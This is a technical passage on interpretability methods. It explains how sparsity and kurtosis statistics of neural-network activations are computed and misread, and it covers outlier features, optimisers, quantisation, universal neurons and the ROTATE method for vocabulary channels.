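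Activity in ferrets' visual cortex became less sparse as the animals matured, which seemed to contradict the theory of sparse coding. To investigate, researchers trained the same network from two starting points that differed only in the neurons' initial thresholds and how strongly they inhibited one another. Sparsity fell during training from one starting point and rose from the other, but both networks ended up with similar sparsity and realistic receptive fields. Because the direction of the change depended on where training began, a rise in sparsity is poor evidence that a network has learned structure.

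### Baselines, signs and inputs

Most of the formulas meet the Rising Tide criterion, so subtracting a baseline first can change the result. Suppose a neuron's activations on four inputs are (21, 20, 20, 20), which have a Gini of about 0.01. Subtracting a baseline of 20 leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), with a Gini of 0.75. Subtracting the mean of 20.25 instead leaves (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), whose absolute values have a Gini of 0.25. If a paper describes its activations only as "centred", readers can't tell which of these was subtracted.

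Rolls and Treves describe a neuron that fired about 20 times a second with no stimulus. Its *a* was 0.69 with the raw rates and 0.19 after subtracting that background, so the same recording can make the neuron look broadly tuned or highly selective. Both values are valid because the raw rates describe the neuron's total output and the differences describe its response to the images.

They also warn that the result depends on the stimuli. With the background subtracted, their neurons had an average *a* of 0.33 over a mixture of faces and other images, but 0.60 over the faces alone. A neuron that responds to most faces is selective among pictures in general but not very selective among faces. Similarly, a language model neuron that responds to French text would have a high lifetime sparsity on a multilingual dataset but a low one on a French dataset.

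Subtraction usually produces negative numbers, which can break a formula designed for firing rates. For (1, −1, 1, −1), the positive and negative entries cancel, so *a* is 0 and *S* is 1.33, above its intended maximum of 1. With absolute values, *a* is 1 and *S* is 0, as it should be for four equally strong responses. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses Willmore and Tolhurst's absolute-value version for recordings that can go below zero. However, taking absolute values makes a neuron that goes strongly positive for one concept and strongly negative for another appear to respond to both in the same way.

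A softmax also deals with negative numbers, but the result then fails the Scaling criterion. In *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) apply a softmax to the values before the activation function at each position in an image and compute the effective number. They divide this by the number of filters, subtract the result from 1, and report the median over positions. The score rose shortly before the error on test images began to rise, so they treat sparsity as a warning of overfitting. But doubling (2, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0, 0) raises the score from 0.37 to 0.68, so the score would also rise if the values merely grew during training.

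### When a neuron counts as active

Networks that use ReLU or a close variant have exact zeros to count. *BitSparse* (2026) counts them in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, of two language models with squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7 per cent of the activations are zero on average. In a much smaller model, the figure was about 50 per cent before the model had learned anything and rose to 82 per cent during training.

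Most current language models have almost no activations that are exactly zero, because they use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. For example, a GELU neuron with an input of −5 outputs about −0.0000014. Leon, whose networks use ReLU, counts a neuron as active above 0.0001 in one task and above 0.0000001 in another. By magnitude, the GELU neuron would be inactive under the first threshold and active under the second. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* uses a threshold between these two, 0.00001, for dormant neurons.

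Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the threshold according to the model's behaviour. In each activation vector, they keep just enough of the largest entries to make up a fraction *p* of the L1 norm, and set the rest to zero. They vary *p* and report the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy, which they call the critical sparsity. This measure is more meaningful than a count above an arbitrary cut-off because it includes a causal test, but it varies substantially between tasks.

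It also varies with the vector. The feed-forward layers in these models compute

$$W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big)$$

where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. "The activations of the layer" could therefore mean the input $x$, the up-projection $W_u x$, the gate $\sigma(W_g x)$ or the product of the last two. The product tolerated the most zeros. The gate did no better than the raw input in most of the models, even though the activation function shrinks many of its entries towards zero.

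### Pooling, tokens and layers

A layer produces activations for thousands of tokens, so reporting a single figure requires either pooling the activations or averaging the statistic across tokens. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* stacks all the activations into one long vector for the Gini, but computes entropy for each input separately and then averages.

Per-token and pooled statistics can give opposite impressions of the same layer. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens, that all neurons are equally active on each token, and that activations on the first token are 100 times as large as on the others. The average Gini per token is 0 and the entropy is at its maximum, so no token has concentrated activity. The pooled Gini is 0.49, entirely because of the first token, and it falls to 0 if the researcher leaves that token out. Many language models have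 a similar imbalance, with a residual stream that is far larger at the first token than at later ones.

Averages can also hide differences. The models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) have fewer than 30 non-zero activations on average across their layers, but the number varies noticeably between and within layers.

Some findings hold only for one part of the network. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* uses the final layer's output at the last token of the prompt. On 500 mathematics problems at five difficulty levels, harder problems gave sparser activations, with correlations stronger than 0.89 for all three statistics tried. The pattern is noisy for individual problems, and weaker and less consistent in earlier layers. In a separate test with prompts of different lengths, sparsity hardly varied with length until the final layers. A study that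 averaged over all layers might therefore have missed the link between difficulty and sparsity.

### Rotating the axes

With any of these choices, we assume that the columns are the right ones. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of two features and two neurons, lowers its Gini from 0.5 to 0. Similarly, one rotation of four-dimensional space turns every entry of table C into 0.5 or −0.5, so the absolute values have a Gini of 0 by row, by column and pooled. The four inputs are still at right angles, and a linear readout can still identify each of them perfectly.

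A *random* rotation usually brings the Gini of a long vector to about 0.41 rather than 0, because the rotated entries look like draws from a Gaussian, and the absolute values of such draws have a Gini of √2 − 1. Their Hoyer measure is about 0.20. A layer with a Gini of 0.41 may therefore have no special relationship to its axes. Computing the statistic before and after a random rotation shows how much it depends on the axes. This check is useful in a transformer, where some coordinates turn out to be special. The participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues doesn't change under rotation, so it can describe a layer whose axes are arbitrary but can't test whether they are arbitrary.

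### What to report

A statement such as "the layer has a Gini of 0.9" leaves nearly all of these choices open. For somebody else to reproduce the number, a paper has to state:

- the model, the layer and the exact vector, including whether it comes before or after the activation function, and any change of axes
- the dataset, the number of inputs, and any tokens left out, such as the first
- whether the formula runs over neurons for one input, over inputs for one neuron, or over everything at once, and whether the final figure is a mean, a median or a pooled value
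- what the researcher subtracted, if anything, and whether the entries are signed values, absolute values, squares or softmax shares
- the threshold for counting a neuron as active
- how many neurons are dead, whether the average includes them, and what score a list of zeros receives
- the formula itself, with its normalisation and the length of the list

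## Using kurtosis to test for special coordinates

In theory, the residual stream of a transformer has no special axes. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices of learned weights, so rotating the stream and the matrices to match would leave the network's function unchanged. Tim Dettmers nevertheless found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why these outliers line up with the axes. They first needed a test for a privileged basis, meaning axes that the network treats differently from random directions. They chose kurtosis because it requires no threshold for what counts as an outlier.

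### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

The test follows from four steps:

1. If the axes have no special role, each feature's direction is effectively random.
2. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector to length 1. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space therefore look like Gaussian draws.
3. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. Scaling a Gaussian or adding independent Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so the coordinates of the sum look Gaussian too.
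4. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the coordinates of the activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3.

Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector and average it over many tokens. This differs from the kurtosis of one neuron over many inputs. The averaging matters because, even for Gaussian noise, the kurtosis of a single vector of 1,280 coordinates typically differs from the theoretical value of 3 by about 0.14.

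An average well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee a high average. If every feature had its own coordinate and the features' strengths happened to be Gaussian, the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider this unlikely because features tend to be sparse. Values well below 3 also suggest a privileged basis. For example, a vector made up of equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, and a random rotation would bring it to about 3.

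The test model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a large batch of text. Kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers, but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations, so the heavy tails came from how the vectors lay relative to the axes.

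### The search for a cause

The first suspected cause of the heavy tails was LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, so it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one learned number for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

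Another possible cause was numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a network might benefit from keeping its large features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the trained model, its loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation in each place. Both learned as well as the original, and their residual kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

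The heavy tails reappeared in the model with one shared rotation, in the coordinates that the layers use for their own calculations, but almost vanished in the model with different rotations. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights, and they become large only if all the layers use the same axes. This made the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, a possible cause. Adam, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's own gradient. Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was probably responsible but said they had not proved it.

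The direction of Adam's steps depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves along that line. Adam's first step is equally large for both weights, so it moves along (1, 1). If we describe the same weights using axes rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's first step, translated back to the original axes, runs along (1, 0). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in transformers, using pairs of models that computed the same function but had rotated copies of the weights inside their attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Under gradient descent, the models in each pair continued to compute the same function. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56 per cent.

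Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training the same 130-million-parameter model with different optimisers. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also scales each weight's step) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent (SGD) with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
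| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. SGD with momentum ended with the best perplexity in the table, so poor learning doesn't explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam, the paper's own optimiser, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the step back. Adam's preferred axes then no longer line up with those of the weights.

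The optimiser is only part of the explanation, because every model in the table also had two architectural changes, normalisation with a single learned scale and a modified attention formula called softmax-1. In an ordinary attention head the weights on the tokens must sum to 1, so even when no token holds useful information, the head must still attend to something, usually the first token. Softmax-1 lets the weights sum to less than 1. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored the ordinary softmax, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 323. Restoring LayerNorm instead gave 188. LayerNorm can therefore contribute to outliers, even though the earlier experiment showed that they can arise without its dependence on the axes.

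The paper's best-known result is that using OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The other tokens' kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. In a smaller model, softmax-1 alone reduced the first token's kurtosis from 515 to 175 but left the other tokens' kurtosis at about 140. OrthoAdam alone reduced the other tokens' kurtosis to 20 but left the first token's at 446. The outliers in the first token and those in the other tokens therefore have partly separate causes.

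Other parts of the architecture matter too. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and compensated for the loss of stability in other ways. In models with 7 billion parameters, this kept their version of kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) attribute outliers to the residual connections. A dense matrix makes each new coordinate a mixture of many old ones, which averages outliers away, but a residual connection adds the old coordinates back unmixed. Ji and colleagues found that KL Shampoo, an optimiser that depends less on the coordinate axes than Adam does, lowered excess kurtosis in ordinary transformers without eliminating it. In transformers with no residual connections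 and a suitable initialisation, excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training. High kurtosis shows that something in training broke the rotational symmetry, but identifying the cause takes experiments like these.

### One outlier can produce the whole reading

Suppose that each of the *D* coordinates of a vector contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that one coordinate also has a constant α added. The sum of the fourth powers is then α⁴ + 6α² + 3*D* on average, and the sum of the squares is α² + *D*. Ignoring the small effect of subtracting the mean, the kurtosis is about

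$$\frac{D\,(\alpha^4 + 6\alpha^2 + 3D)}{(\alpha^2 + D)^2}$$

With 1,000 coordinates, 999 of them pure noise, the kurtosis is about 4.2 when α is 6 and about 614 when α is 60. A single coordinate can therefore produce a kurtosis of 614, so a value that high doesn't show that there is structure throughout the layer.

The formula is easier to interpret if we write *s* for the outlier's share of the sum of squares, α²/(α² + *D*). It then becomes

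$$D s^2 + 6s(1-s) + 3(1-s)^2$$

For a large outlier, almost all of the kurtosis comes from the first term, which is proportional to the width of the layer. The maximum kurtosis, with the mean subtracted, is *D* − 2 + 1/(*D* − 1). Layer B in the comparison of formulas, with one activation of 8 and seven of 1, reaches this maximum, which is 6.14 for eight entries.

Raw kurtosis values from models of different widths are therefore not comparable. Widening the layer from 1,000 to 4,000 coordinates raises the kurtosis from 614 to 900 with an outlier of 60, but lowers it from 4.2 to 3.3 with an outlier of 6. Kaul and colleagues found that kurtosis increased with the size of their models. Dividing their figures by the maximum for each width shows how much of the increase is due to width alone.

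| Parameters | Width | First token | Share of maximum | Other tokens | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 314 | 62% | 78 | 15% |
| 130 million | 768 | 515 | 67% | 142 | 18% |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 820 | 80% | 162 | 16% |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 1,657 | 81% | 352 | 17% |

For tokens after the first, kurtosis more than quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but kurtosis as a share of the maximum hardly changes. The first token's kurtosis doubles between the two largest models, and almost all of that increase also comes from width. Comparisons between models should therefore report kurtosis as a share of the maximum, or at least report the width.

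Kurtosis doesn't measure the number of special coordinates either, since a layer with more of them can have lower kurtosis. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, replacing the single outlier of 60 with ten outliers of that size, five positive and five negative, lowers the kurtosis from 614 to about 95.

A single extreme token can distort an average kurtosis over tokens, just as it can distort the pooled Gini. If the first of 256 tokens had a kurtosis of 1,657 and the others had 3, the average would be about 9.5. Kaul and colleagues avoid this by reporting the first token separately.

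### Size and position

Researchers call the most extreme outliers massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how these outliers develop in the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few coordinates, for only a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them with equally large values of the opposite sign. The same coordinates spike together each time, in nearly fixed proportions.

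Per-token kurtosis measures the size of such outliers but, like the row scores of tables C and D in the previous section, does not depend on their position. For example, suppose that every token has one outlier of 60 in each of two layers with 1,000 coordinates. The outlier is always in coordinate 7 in the first layer and is equally likely to be in any coordinate in the second. Every token has a kurtosis of about 614 in both layers, although only the second layer's outlier could carry information about the text.

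Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, therefore reports a second statistic alongside excess kurtosis, called the fixed-dimension ratio. To calculate it, Vemula averages each coordinate's absolute activation over all tokens, then divides the largest average by the median average. The ratio would be about 75 for the first imaginary layer and about 1 for the second. The kurtosis that He and colleagues use can also tell the layers apart, because they calculate each coordinate's root mean square over all inputs before applying the formula. Their kurtosis is about 613 for the first layer and 1 for the second. Their scale starts at 1 rather than 3, so their values can't be compared with those of Elhage and colleagues.

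Vemula used these statistics to test whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the model's answer. The test models had two streams, one that layers could overwrite and a protected one used to produce the output. In models with 290 million parameters, the fixed-dimension ratio was 7.0 in the protected stream, down from 28.3 in a standard transformer. But the outlier remained, concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.4 times its average size. In the standard model, it was no larger on the first token than elsewhere.

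Penalising frequent writes to the protected stream lowered the fixed-dimension ratio slightly further, to 6.3, but the share of layers in which one particular coordinate was the largest rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The outlier had shrunk but stayed at the same coordinate in more layers. The ratio therefore depends on an outlier's size as well as its position, since shrinking an outlier lowers the ratio even if the outlier never moves. The experiments used small models and one random seed for each design.

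### Predicting trouble with quantisation

Outliers cause problems for quantisation, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. A simple method divides each vector by its largest entry and rounds the results to evenly spaced levels. With 4 bits, there are seven levels on each side of zero. If the largest coordinate is 60, the levels are 8.6 apart and everything smaller than 4.3 becomes zero, which would erase nearly all of the noise in the example above. Without the outlier, the levels would be about 0.5 apart.

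Several experiments link high kurtosis to this kind of damage. In standard transformers that He and colleagues trained with Adam, kurtosis ranged from 26 to 61, and rounding to 8 bits raised perplexity from about 15 or 16 to between 59 and 216. With SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, kurtosis was 5.1 and perplexity rose only from 14.8 to 16.4. Among the models trained with Adam, however, the one with the highest kurtosis had the smallest rise in perplexity.

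*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in how they pass information between tokens. Kurtosis in the residual stream closely tracked the damage from 4-bit rounding. In a standard attention model, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits raised perplexity by 98 per cent, but rotating the activations first reduced the increase to 11 per cent. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from the outliers being aligned with the axes.

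Kurtosis is a much poorer guide to how much accuracy a model keeps after rounding when the models compared were trained with different optimisers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimisers until they reached the same loss, then rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits. The accuracy that remained had little or no correlation with kurtosis at the output of the last block, or with the ratio of the largest entry to the median. Models trained with Shampoo had the highest ratios and, at most sizes, lost the least accuracy. Vlassis and colleagues explain that a measurement in one place doesn't capture how rounding errors grow or shrink as they pass through the network.

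The kurtosis of the weights can mislead as well. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) followed a model through training and found that its weights became less heavy-tailed while its tolerance of 4-bit rounding collapsed. High activation kurtosis is therefore a reasonable warning sign for simple quantisation methods, but not a way to rank models.

### What the outlier coordinates carry

A coordinate that stands out may not represent a concept. Nazari and colleagues tested what the largest coordinate contributes in an ordinary attention model. Setting it to zero in the inputs to the attention layers raised perplexity by 2,765 per cent, while replacing it with its average over all tokens raised perplexity by only 7.9 per cent. The model therefore depended far more on the coordinate having a large value than on how that value varied with the text. The coordinate acted mainly as a constant, like the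 bias terms that many networks add to their layers.

Sun and colleagues reach a similar view of massive activations, which they describe as "implicit parameters" of the model. They found that changing the normalisation could suppress these activations with no loss in language modelling. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate at the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. That coordinate has a clear causal role as a switch for other coordinates, but it doesn't need to represent anything in the text to play that role.

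Researchers still disagree about why these outliers arise. Vemula takes their return in the protected stream as a sign that they serve a function. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the outliers' growth during training closely follows the model's resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Either account could be right even if no outlier coordinate represents a concept.

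Models also seem to work well without special coordinates. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues trained with built-in rotations had a residual kurtosis of 3 and predicted text as well as the original model, so whatever concepts they used must have been in directions that didn't line up with the axes. Kurtosis would also miss the kind of structure Guda reports, which is organised around the direction of whichever token the model is about to predict and so has no fixed axis.

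## Using kurtosis to find selective neurons

Researchers also compute kurtosis for one neuron at a time, over many inputs, to look for neurons that respond to a single concept. This is a lifetime measure, unlike the kurtosis across a token's coordinates that reveals special axes. A neuron that is usually inactive but occasionally very active has a heavy-tailed activation distribution, and therefore high kurtosis.

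### Neurons that recur across models

The main evidence for this use of kurtosis comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). The researchers expected neurons that several networks learn independently to be easier to interpret than others, so they looked for such neurons in five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. Because the best match among so many candidates can correlate fairly well by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the resulting average correlation.

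The difference was above 0.5 for 1,253 neurons, or 1.3 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, though they acknowledge there is no principled threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small model, but was 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small.

The universal neurons had very high kurtosis and a strong positive skew. Their values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of neurons that respond only when a particular feature is present. The other neurons typically had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian.

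These figures are for pre-activations, the inputs to the activation function. Kurtosis computed on the function's outputs would be harder to interpret, because the function can create a heavy tail by itself. For example, if a neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero, a ReLU sets almost 98 per cent of them to zero and raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 190.

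Gurnee and colleagues also checked what the universal neurons respond to, using several hundred automated tests that compared activations with labels such as whether a token contains a digit. Many neurons had simple interpretations, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous token, plurals or places in Canada. High kurtosis therefore goes together with two independent signs of structure: recurrence across models and a clear interpretation.

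But a high kurtosis among universal neurons doesn't mean that most high-kurtosis neurons are universal. If 90 per cent of the universal neurons were in the top tenth of all neurons by kurtosis, only 1,128 of the about 9,830 neurons in that tenth would be universal, or 11 per cent. That is nine times the overall rate, so kurtosis is useful for narrowing a search, but it is a poor basis for claiming that any one neuron is universal.

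### Rarity and meaning

Consider a neuron that outputs 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, and its fourth moment about the mean is $p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)\,(1 - 3p(1-p))$. Dividing by the square of the variance gives

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{1 - 3p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

For a neuron that fires on 1 per cent of inputs, the kurtosis is about 98. The formula depends only on how often the neuron fires, so the result is the same whether or not those inputs have anything in common. The table below compares some imaginary neurons, assuming that no two concepts occur in the same input.

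| What the neuron responds to | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One concept, on 1% of inputs | 98 |
| Two unrelated concepts, on 0.5% of inputs each | 98 |
| The same two concepts, one three times as strongly | 162 |
| Two unrelated concepts, on 0.05% of inputs each | 998 |
| One concept, on 50% of inputs | 1 |

A polysemantic neuron can therefore have a higher kurtosis than a monosemantic one, either because its concepts are rarer or because it responds to them with different strengths. A perfect detector of a common concept has the lowest possible kurtosis, because kurtosis over inputs measures how rare a neuron's activations are, not whether they share one meaning.

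Rarity also makes kurtosis hard to estimate from small samples. If a neuron fires *n* times in *N* inputs, always with the same strength, its kurtosis is about *N*/*n* when *n* is much smaller than *N*. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 could easily fire once, giving a kurtosis of about 10,000, or twice, giving about 5,000. In the sample that Gurnee and colleagues used, the same neuron would fire about 10,000 times.

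The rarity effect makes a recent finding about larger models harder to interpret. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that the average kurtosis of recurring neurons rises with model size, both in Pythia language models and in OpenCLIP models, which relate images to text. The kurtosis of the other neurons stays close to the Gaussian value or falls slightly. Recurring neurons may become more monosemantic as models grow, or their concepts may become narrower. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of such narrowing, including a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model that split into neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger one. If a neuron's concept goes from appearing in 1 per cent of inputs to 0.1 per cent, its kurtosis rises tenfold, even if the neuron was already perfectly monosemantic.

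*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to find neurons in a multilingual model that are necessary for a particular language. For each neuron and each language, it takes the kurtosis of attribution scores over many inputs, and selects neurons whose kurtosis is especially high for the target language. This method favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few French sentences, and could miss a neuron that matters equally for all of them, because its scores in French would be nearly constant. *CRANE* uses its kurtosis threshold only to set how many neurons to intervene on, not to define language specificity, which seems the right way to use kurtosis.

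A neuron with a kurtosis of about 3 can also respond to a concept. If the rest of a neuron's activity is Gaussian noise, and a concept on 1 per cent of inputs raises the pre-activation by two standard deviations of that noise, the kurtosis is only 3.14. Even a rise of five standard deviations gives only 6.7. A neuron that takes part in many features may look Gaussian too, because its activity is a sum of many small contributions.

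Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found concepts in units that look close to Gaussian. They studied coordinates of the layer outputs in Llama-3.2-3B, using five datasets of texts labelled by topic or emotion. Across the texts for a single concept, the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0. But in the most strongly active units, different concepts tended to occupy different ranges of activation, with limited overlap. Across the models they tested, changing only the activations within one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole unit. Selecting for high kurtosis would miss units like these. If two equally common concepts have Gaussian activations whose means are four standard deviations apart, the unit separates them well but has an overall kurtosis of 1.7.

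To measure whether a neuron responds to a single meaning, researchers have to examine what its activating inputs have in common, as coherence scores do for SAE latents. *TopK Language Models* (2025) proposes such a measure for neurons, called semantic entropy. It takes the tokens with high average activation on a neuron and computes an entropy from their similarity in meaning. A low value means the tokens form a coherent group.

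### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Another approach is to look at the tokens a neuron promotes, which requires only the model's weights. A transformer ends by multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix *U*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Multiplying a neuron's output weights *w* by *U* shows roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit when it fires. The kurtosis of the resulting list, $z = wU$, is high if the neuron affects a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all.

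Gurnee and colleagues used this statistic to sort neurons by function. High kurtosis with a positive skew indicates a neuron that promotes a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. With a negative skew, it indicates a neuron that suppresses a set of tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis. Promoting neurons became more common from about the middle layers onward, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the final layer.

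*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested whether vocabulary kurtosis picks out neurons already known to encode a single concept. Hong and colleagues had identified such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and shown that ablating them damages the model's ability to produce knowledge about the concept. The median concept neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 per cent in OLMo. Some rise in kurtosis is unsurprising, because these neurons are also known for promoting coherent sets of tokens, so the ablations are the important part of this evidence. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a threshold at the 90th percentile would admit about 1,000.

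Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked vocabulary kurtosis as OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. Median excess kurtosis was near zero in the untrained model and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers. High vocabulary kurtosis therefore results from training.

The rarity calculation also applies to tokens instead of inputs. If the effects are equally strong, a neuron that promotes 50 tokens about riding has the same vocabulary kurtosis as one that promotes 25 about riding and 25 about fees, so measuring kurtosis from the weights can't distinguish the two.

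### Searching for directions with high kurtosis

Avrahamy and colleagues instead search for high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into several directions called vocabulary channels, each of which should represent one concept. Starting from a weight vector *w*, it looks for a vector *v* of the same length that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

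Kurt is excess kurtosis. The first term rewards directions that affect few tokens, the rest penalises directions that point away from the neuron's own weights, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Because the vector's length is fixed, maximising kurtosis favours single concepts over mixtures. Suppose one direction raises the logits of 50 riding tokens by 10, and another, at right angles to it, does the same for 50 fee tokens. A vector of the same length halfway between them raises all 100 logits by only 7.1. The sum of the squares stays at 5,000, but the sum of the fourth powers falls from 500,000 to 250,000, so the excess kurtosis falls by about half.

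Running the search repeatedly from different starting points mostly finds the same direction. ROTATE therefore works in a loop:

1. Find a channel by gradient descent.
2. Identify the tokens whose logits lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean.
3. Set those tokens' scores to zero in all later searches.
4. Start again from the original weight vector, for 50 rounds in the main experiments.

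The masking is essential. In a 20-round test, the channels accounted for 78 per cent of the length of the weight vector with masking but only 19 per cent without it. Subtracting each channel from the weights, the standard approach in related methods, worked less well than masking. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds gave similar results, with an average overlap of 0.8 between the top tokens of matching channels.

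For example, the loop can find a neuron in Gemma-2-2B that is strongly positive on technical text about negation and polarity, and strongly negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its channels include one for "negative" and "positive", another for contractions such as "didn't", and another for words meaning "until" in several languages.

A neuron's raw weights usually don't promote the top tokens of its channels. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the median rank of these tokens by raw weights was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected by chance. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens that simple projection misses. It also means that a coherent token list isn't enough to show that a channel belongs to the neuron, so the evidence has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

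For the first behavioural test, a language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 texts that matched it and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly, and the faithfulness score is the fraction of channels that passed. For the completeness score, a judge model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the description of the best-aligned channel from among five, so random guessing would score 0.20. The baselines used the latents of existing SAEs that aligned best with the neuron's weights, and the table reports the better of the two baselines.

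| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs in every layer, although about half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison does not show that SAEs are worse in general, because these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, not on neuron weights, and each neuron had only 15 SAE latents but up to 50 ROTATE channels.

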